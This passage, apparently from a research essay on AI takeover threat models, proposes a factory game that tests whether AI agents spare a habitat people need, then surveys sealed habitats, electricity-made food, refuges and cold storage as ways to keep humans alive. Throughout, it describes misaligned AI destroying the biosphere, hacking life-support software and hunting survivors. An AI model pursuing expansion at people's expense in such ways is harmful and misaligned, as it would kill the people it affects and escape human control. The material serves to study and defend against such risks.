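where H is the amount of habitat at the start of the month. If d is 1, the agents depend on the habitat completely, and if d is 0, they don't need it at all. Simulated people always need it and die if it collapses.

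Making 10 units each preserves the habitat and earns every agent 120 over a year. If they all make 20, they destroy it in the first month. With d at 1, they then earn only 20 each, because their factories stop. With d at 0, they earn 240, so sparing the people would cost them half their income. Restraint pays better than running every factory at full speed as long as d is above about 0.55. The researchers would keep the rest of the prompt the same and compare how each model behaved at the two extremes:

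| When the agents need the habitat | When only people need it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They preserve it | They preserve it | They give weight to people, or are playing an expected part |
| They preserve it | They destroy it | They were protecting themselves and are indifferent to people |
| They destroy it | They destroy it | They plan or coordinate badly, and may also be indifferent |
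| They destroy it | They preserve it | The mention of people changed their behaviour |

Two checks would help rule out other explanations. The researchers could have a single agent run all five factories, which would remove any problem of coordination. They could also ask the agent to predict the next month's habitat before each decision, to check that it understood the consequences. Replacing the simulated people with volunteers whose pay depended on the habitat would make the harm real but small.

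A longer version could pit aligned AI agents against unaligned ones. Researchers would instruct some agents to keep people alive and others only to expand, and both groups could spend their income on more factories. The careless group might start with 1%, 10% or 30% of the factories, and the majority could vote to shut down any factory. Researchers could also add the competitive pressure of the Production Web by closing the slowest-growing firm each year. They would have to choose how much faster dirty factories grow, so the game couldn't show whether carelessness is an advantage in the real world. But it could test whether aligned agents notice a careless rival and stop it while they are still much larger.

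## Whether people could live in sealed or off-world habitats

Aligned AI systems that failed to stop a careless rival could still try to keep people alive indoors with *closed life support*, a sealed system that recycles air, water and food. Engineers have worked on such systems for more than fifty years, mostly for use in space. Their best trials have supported four to eight people for a year or two, always with electricity from outside.

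In one way, these trials were harder than living on a ruined Earth would be. A spacecraft has to reuse nearly everything because it has nothing useful around it. A damaged Earth would still have seawater, metal ores, normal air pressure and nearly all its oxygen, so people would mostly have to clean and cool what they took in.

### Biosphere 2

On 26 September 1991, eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a greenhouse near Oracle, Arizona, for two years. *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System* (Nelson, Dempster and colleagues, 1994) gives its area as 1.28 hectares and its volume as 180,000 cubic metres. It contained a rainforest, savannah, desert, marsh and ocean, and a farm of about 2,000 square metres. Sunlight fed the plants, but electricity for power, heating and cooling came from outside.

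The crew composted their crop waste, cleaned their sewage in tanks of water plants and grew about four-fifths of their food, though they lost a lot of weight. Oxygen was a bigger problem. In just under a year it fell from 20.9% of the air to 16.0%, which was like living at an altitude of 3,300 metres. After 16 months it was 14%, and the crew had headaches and fatigue, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*. The managers pumped in oxygen when the crew's doctor could no longer do a simple mathematical task.

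The soil was the main cause of the oxygen loss. The builders had laid it up to five metres deep to help the ecosystems mature, and it contained about 540 tonnes of organic carbon. That was more than 5,000 times as much carbon as the air contained, whereas Earth's soils hold only about twice as much as the atmosphere. Microbes used up oxygen as they broke the carbon down into carbon dioxide. Plants could have turned the carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the geochemists Jeff Severinghaus and Wally Broecker worked out that the building's concrete absorbed much of it first. A machine the crew used to remove carbon dioxide accounted for just under a fifth of the first year's oxygen loss.

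Small habitats leave little room for such mistakes. Earth has about 500 million cubic metres of air per person, while Biosphere 2 had 22,500. Carbon dioxide stayed in its air for about four days on average, compared with about three years outdoors, so an imbalance that would take years to appear on Earth could show up within a week.

### Lunar Palace 1

Lunar Palace 1, a later and much smaller building at Beihang University in Beijing, did much better. It has a floor area of 160 square metres and a volume of 500 cubic metres. *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 370-day trial there. Two groups of four volunteers took turns inside. They grew 35 kinds of plants on 120 square metres of stacked shelves, mostly under lamps, and raised mealworms for protein.

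The system recycled 98.2% of its materials, including all the oxygen and water, but that figure overstates its independence because water dominates the total. Each person used about 18.6 kilograms of water a day but ate only about half a kilogram of food by dry weight. The crew produced 73% of their food by dry weight, and the rest came from outside. At that rate, each person would need about 50 kilograms of dry food from outside every year, or about 400 million tonnes for the whole world.

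The air was stable but sensitive. The second group breathed out about 10% more carbon dioxide than the first. After they moved in, the gas built up to levels that slowed the plants' growth, which made the problem worse. The operators brought it back under control by changing the hours of light and how fast waste fermented.

They also cut the power for two to four hours at a time. Carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million an hour, then returned to normal within a day. If the power had stayed off, carbon dioxide would have exceeded NASA's limit for the International Space Station in about 15 hours and reached around 4%, which is immediately dangerous, in five or six days.

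### The International Space Station

The space station relies on machines instead of plants. NASA reports that it now recovers 98% of its water, up from 93–94%, after engineers added a device that extracts more water from urine. With a 2% loss each time the water is recycled, half would be gone after about 34 cycles without resupply.

The International Space Station makes oxygen by splitting water with electricity. Once planned upgrades work together, it should recover about half the oxygen in the carbon dioxide the crew exhale, according to NASA's *Exploration Lessons from the International Space Station* (2023). An earlier reactor for this job failed because its catalyst became contaminated and degraded. Nearly all the crew's food comes from Earth.

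*Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) describes how life-support machines depend on each other. Urine becomes drinking water, and some of that water becomes oxygen, so a blocked toilet can disrupt the water supply, the air and the temperature control. The oxygen generator alone has nine replaceable units. NASA considers reliability at least as important as recycling. Without reliable equipment, a long mission would have to carry thousands of pounds of spare parts, and new faults keep appearing in space no matter how much engineers test the equipment on the ground.

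| | Biosphere 2 | Lunar Palace 1 | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a time | 8 | 4 | Usually 7 |
| Length | 2 years | 370 days | Occupied since 2000 |
| Oxygen | Fell to 14% before a top-up | Fully recycled | Made from water; half recoverable from carbon dioxide after upgrades |
| Water | Recycled inside | Fully recycled | 98% recovered |
| Food produced inside | About 80% | 73% by dry weight | Almost none |
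| Other outside supplies | Electricity, cooling, extra oxygen | Electricity, equipment | Equipment, spare parts, fuel |

None of these habitats could make its own pumps, lamps or sensors. A settlement cut off from Earth would die within years without replacements. This matters less in a contest between aligned and unaligned AI, because the aligned side would have factories and robots to supply the parts. People in sealed habitats would depend on industry, which both sides need, instead of ecosystems. But nobody has tested such a habitat with even a hundred people, or for long enough to raise a child in it.

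### Food without sunlight

People could do without farmland if factories turned electricity into food. The most promising method uses bacteria that live on hydrogen:

1. Electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen.
2. Machines capture carbon dioxide from the air.
3. Bacteria in a tank use the hydrogen's energy to turn the carbon dioxide, along with ammonia and minerals, into more bacteria.
4. A centrifuge and a dryer remove the water, leaving a protein-rich powder.

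Alvarado, García Martínez and colleagues (2020), in *Food in space from hydrogen oxidizing bacteria*, added up the electricity used in each step. Producing a kilogram of bacterial powder takes 27 to 38 kilowatt-hours, mostly to make the hydrogen, and the powder contains about 5.6 kilowatt-hours of food energy. The process therefore converts 15–21% of the electricity into food energy.

Figures in *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) lead to a similar result. About 70% of the energy in the electricity used to make hydrogen ends up in the hydrogen, and about 32% of the hydrogen's energy ends up in the bacteria. The rest of the plant uses 17–36% of all the electricity, so the overall efficiency is 14–19%.

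That efficiency is for whole bacteria, which are suitable as animal feed. People who ate them in large amounts could develop gout, because bacteria contain a lot of DNA and RNA, which the human body turns into uric acid. Leger and colleagues assume that a factory making human food would keep only the protein, which discards nearly half the energy and reduces the efficiency to about 8%. An estimate of 15% is therefore reasonable only if factories can remove the DNA and RNA using little energy and keep nearly everything else.

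Crops under lamps need far more electricity. *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations* estimates that they turn about 1–2% of it into food energy. Lunar Palace 1 probably did about as well. If its lamps were as good as modern LEDs, they used roughly 4 to 7 kilowatts per person to grow three-quarters of the crew's food.

Its volunteers ate about 2,060 kilocalories a day on average, which is almost exactly 100 watts. Feeding 8.2 billion people at that rate would take this much electricity:

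| Food source | Efficiency | Per person | For everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hydrogen-fed bacteria | 15% | 670 watts | 5.5 terawatts |
| Protein from the same bacteria | 8% | 1,250 watts | 10 terawatts |
| Microalgae under lamps | 4% | 2,500 watts | 21 terawatts |
| Crops under lamps | 1.5% | 6,700 watts | 55 terawatts |

The world uses about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms and generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity. Even the option that needs the least power would take one and a half times today's electricity supply. Growing crops would take between 41 terawatts at 2% efficiency and 82 at 1%.

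Nobody could live on the bacteria alone, because they are about half protein and contain too little fat and carbohydrate. *Power-to-food* (García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making food from carbon dioxide. Hydrogen-fed bacteria and synthetic fats were the most energy-efficient, at 10% or more, while synthetic carbohydrates looked too expensive to compete. If a tenth of people's calories came from lamp-grown crops and the rest from sources that were 15% efficient, producing the food would take about 10 terawatts, half of it for the crops.

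These factories barely exist yet. Fasihi, Jouzi and colleagues (2025), in *Global potential of sustainable single-cell protein based on variable renewable electricity*, outline a plan that starts in 2028 and reaches 30 million tonnes of protein a year by 2050, less than a fifth of what the world's people need. At the best sites, 60 grams of protein would cost about 35 euro cents in 2028. Some of these researchers work for Solar Foods, a Finnish company that makes this kind of protein. According to a study described in AlphaGalileo's *Industrial-scale biotech production of proteins and vitamins economically viable*, the factories have great economic potential but need a more efficient way to make hydrogen.

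### What it would cost a growing economy

If the weather outside were deadly, cooling might take 500 watts per person on top of the power needed for food, and filters and water treatment perhaps another 100. Allowing for a better diet, about 2 kilowatts per person in total seems a reasonable guess, or 16 terawatts for everyone.

To supply these 16 terawatts and still have 20 for everything else, the economy would have to expand its energy supply to 36 terawatts, slightly less than one doubling. Bacterial food alone would require about a third of a doubling, and crops grown under lamps would require nearly two. The aligned side would therefore fall behind by four months to two years if the economy doubled every year, or by six days to a month if energy production doubled every 16 days.

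The burden also shrinks as the economy grows, because people's need for food doesn't rise with industrial output. At 6 petawatts, roughly what solar panels on all the world's land could supply, 16 terawatts would be less than 0.3% of the total. This supports Christiano's view that keeping people alive would take very little of a large economy's income. It would seriously handicap the aligned side only early on, when it would have to supply the power before its economy had grown much.

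### Whether shelter would be ready in time

Buildings and food factories would take longer than the power supply. If construction grew in step with the economy, finishing them would take

t = T × log₂(1 + 0.69N / RT)

years, where T is the doubling time in years, N is the amount needed and R is the amount that builders could add per year today.

The world adds roughly five billion square metres of floor space a year. Giving everyone ten square metres of sealed space would require 82 billion square metres. If construction started at the current rate and that rate doubled every year, the work would take about three and a half years. If the rate doubled every 16 days, it would take about four months. Sealing existing buildings would be faster.

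Food factories look slower still. ALLFED, a research group that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, has examined a related method that feeds bacteria on methane. It estimates that with round-the-clock construction, new factories could meet 7–11% of the world's protein needs by the end of the first year. They would supply only about 2% of the world's calories, enough for around 160 million people if they could live on this food alone. Starting at that rate and growing with the economy, construction of enough factories for everyone would take about five years if the economy doubled every year, or five months if it doubled every 16 days.

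This may be soon enough for damage that builds up as industry grows, because covering the land with solar panels or overheating the planet would take about eight years or more at one doubling a year. Starting late wouldn't matter much, because an economy that had already doubled five times could build all the food factories in about a year. At one doubling every 16 days, the factories would be ready a few weeks after the last farmland disappeared, and people could live on stored grain until then. All of this assumes that the aligned side notices the problem and puts its builders to work on it.

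If a sudden attack made crops fail everywhere next month, grain stocks would run out long before the factories were ready. The cheapest protection would be to store more food. A year's supply for everyone would take about 60% of one annual grain harvest.

### Filters, sensors and the second-strongest AI

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin criticizes the scenario for giving one side enormous powers while leaving everyone else roughly where they are now. He argues that the second-strongest AI could fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors by 2030, but his argument depends on how well those defences would work.

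He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, and immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of three. Stronger immune defences could provide another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these factors give an 18-fold reduction in transmission. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so even measles would stop or nearly stop spreading. The calculation assumes that the three measures work independently and that nearly every building has them.

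Buterin says that defences like these have three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, control physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control all of them.
2. The leading AI can't hack everyone's defences and disable them at once.
3. The leading AI doesn't control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

*AI 2027* fails at least the first of these, because its misaligned AI has captured governments and armies on both sides before it attacks. The second matters especially for sealed buildings. If software controls the air supply, an attacker could harm the people inside by hacking the software, without touching the atmosphere. Buterin thinks defenders will eventually win in cybersecurity, because programmers will be able to use AI to find flaws in their code before they release it. He accepts that an attacker with the only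 superintelligent bug-finder would have the advantage at first.

He also concedes that his arguments about disease don't cover mirror life or killer drones the size of mosquitoes. He thinks neither could produce the sudden, clean victory in *AI 2027*. He also thinks it is easier to see how to defend against them, but he doesn't describe any defenses. Filters would help keep mirror bacteria out of buildings, but they wouldn't protect crops or forests. If such bacteria could infect most plants, people would need the food factories as well as the filters.

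Buterin thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a powerful position, even if the attack would still harm defenders. This seems right for an AI with a lot to lose, but a group with 1% of the world's resources that expected to lose anyway would have less reason to hold back.

### Sealed cities, refuges, space and cold storage

An aligned AI that couldn't protect the biosphere would have to decide how many people to protect, and where.

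| Option | Who survives | What it costs | Whether an attacker can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cities | Nearly everyone, if finished in time | About 16 terawatts, plus construction | Easily, because cities are large and can't move |
| Small refuges | Thousands or perhaps millions | About 2 gigawatts per million people | Yes, if it can find them |
| Space settlements | Very few at first | Tonnes of launched equipment per person | Yes, and the habitats are fragile |
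| Storing humans | Nobody, until revival works | Probably little power | Yes, but the stores could be small, hidden and scattered |

Sealed cities are the only option that would save most people. Biosphere 2 cost roughly $150 million for a crew of eight, and at that price per person, sealed cities would cost more than a thousand years of today's world output. This is a poor estimate, because residents would not need their own rainforest and ocean, and robots could mass-produce simpler buildings. It does show how far the trials were from being affordable.

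If people lived in sealed cities, an attacker would gain little by making the outside air worse. It would have to destroy power stations, pumps and factories, and its own machines would need similar equipment. The contest would be more even, but humans would still be more fragile than computers, which can lose power for a month and start again. In a sealed shelter with 25 cubic metres of air per person, carbon dioxide would become dangerous about two days after the ventilation stopped. People could survive longer if they had chemical scrubbers or could open a filtered vent to the outside.

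An aligned AI would have little excuse not to build some refuges, because they would not need much power. Ten thousand people would need about 20 megawatts, less than a large data centre uses, and a million would need about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. Alvarado and colleagues suggest that bacterial food could support refuges underground, under water or in space, from which people might later repopulate Earth. A few survivors could still tell an aligned AI what they wanted, so it would keep its purpose, though nearly everyone else would have died.

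A refuge's main defence would be secrecy, which would be hard to maintain for years because all the energy people used would leave as heat that an attacker could look for. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, drones hunt down the last survivors in bunkers and submarines, but no study seems to have examined how well refuges would withstand an AI searching for them. The survivors' chances would probably depend on whether the aligned side still had forces to protect them.

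Space is farther from the attacker but much more expensive. Alvarado and colleagues estimate that feeding five people on bacteria during a three-year Moon mission would mean launching the equivalent of 13.6 tonnes into low orbit, including power, cooling and the fuel to go farther. Packaged food would take 39 tonnes. At 2.7 tonnes per person, bacterial food systems for everyone on Earth would weigh 22 billion tonnes. Even at $200 a kilogram, launching them would cost about 40 times the world's yearly output. Settlers could eventually make most of what they needed from local rock and ice, but they would need a whole industry to do it.

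People who moved to space would also face the greatest habitat asymmetry. On a ruined Earth, people might still be able to go outside with a mask or a cooling suit. In space, a serious hole in the wall could kill everyone in the room, while the attacker's machines could work in a vacuum. Distance would give the settlers more warning of an attack, but they would have nowhere to escape to.

The most extreme option is to store people and revive them later. Christiano considers this workable but says most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was necessary. Nobody has yet revived a person after years in cold storage. Doctors have delivered healthy babies from embryos frozen for about 30 years, so frozen embryos could preserve the species, though not anyone alive today.

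If frozen people could be revived, they would be easier to protect than a city. Packed tightly, the bodies of everyone alive would fill about half a cubic kilometre, and an aligned AI could scatter them among many hidden sites. They would need no food or air, but they would still need cooling, and an attacker who disabled it for long enough would kill them.

People in storage also can't work out what they want, give their aligned AI new instructions or notice if it starts to go wrong. Christiano points out that it may be hard to separate people as a source of values from people as something to value. An AI that treated its humans only as a record of their preferences might store everyone at the first sign of danger, even though most of them would rather stay awake and take the risk.

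Buterin briefly suggests copying people's minds into robots and keeping backups on Mars. If that worked, and if the copies were the same people, they would need only what machines need, so habitat asymmetry would disappear for anyone willing to be copied.
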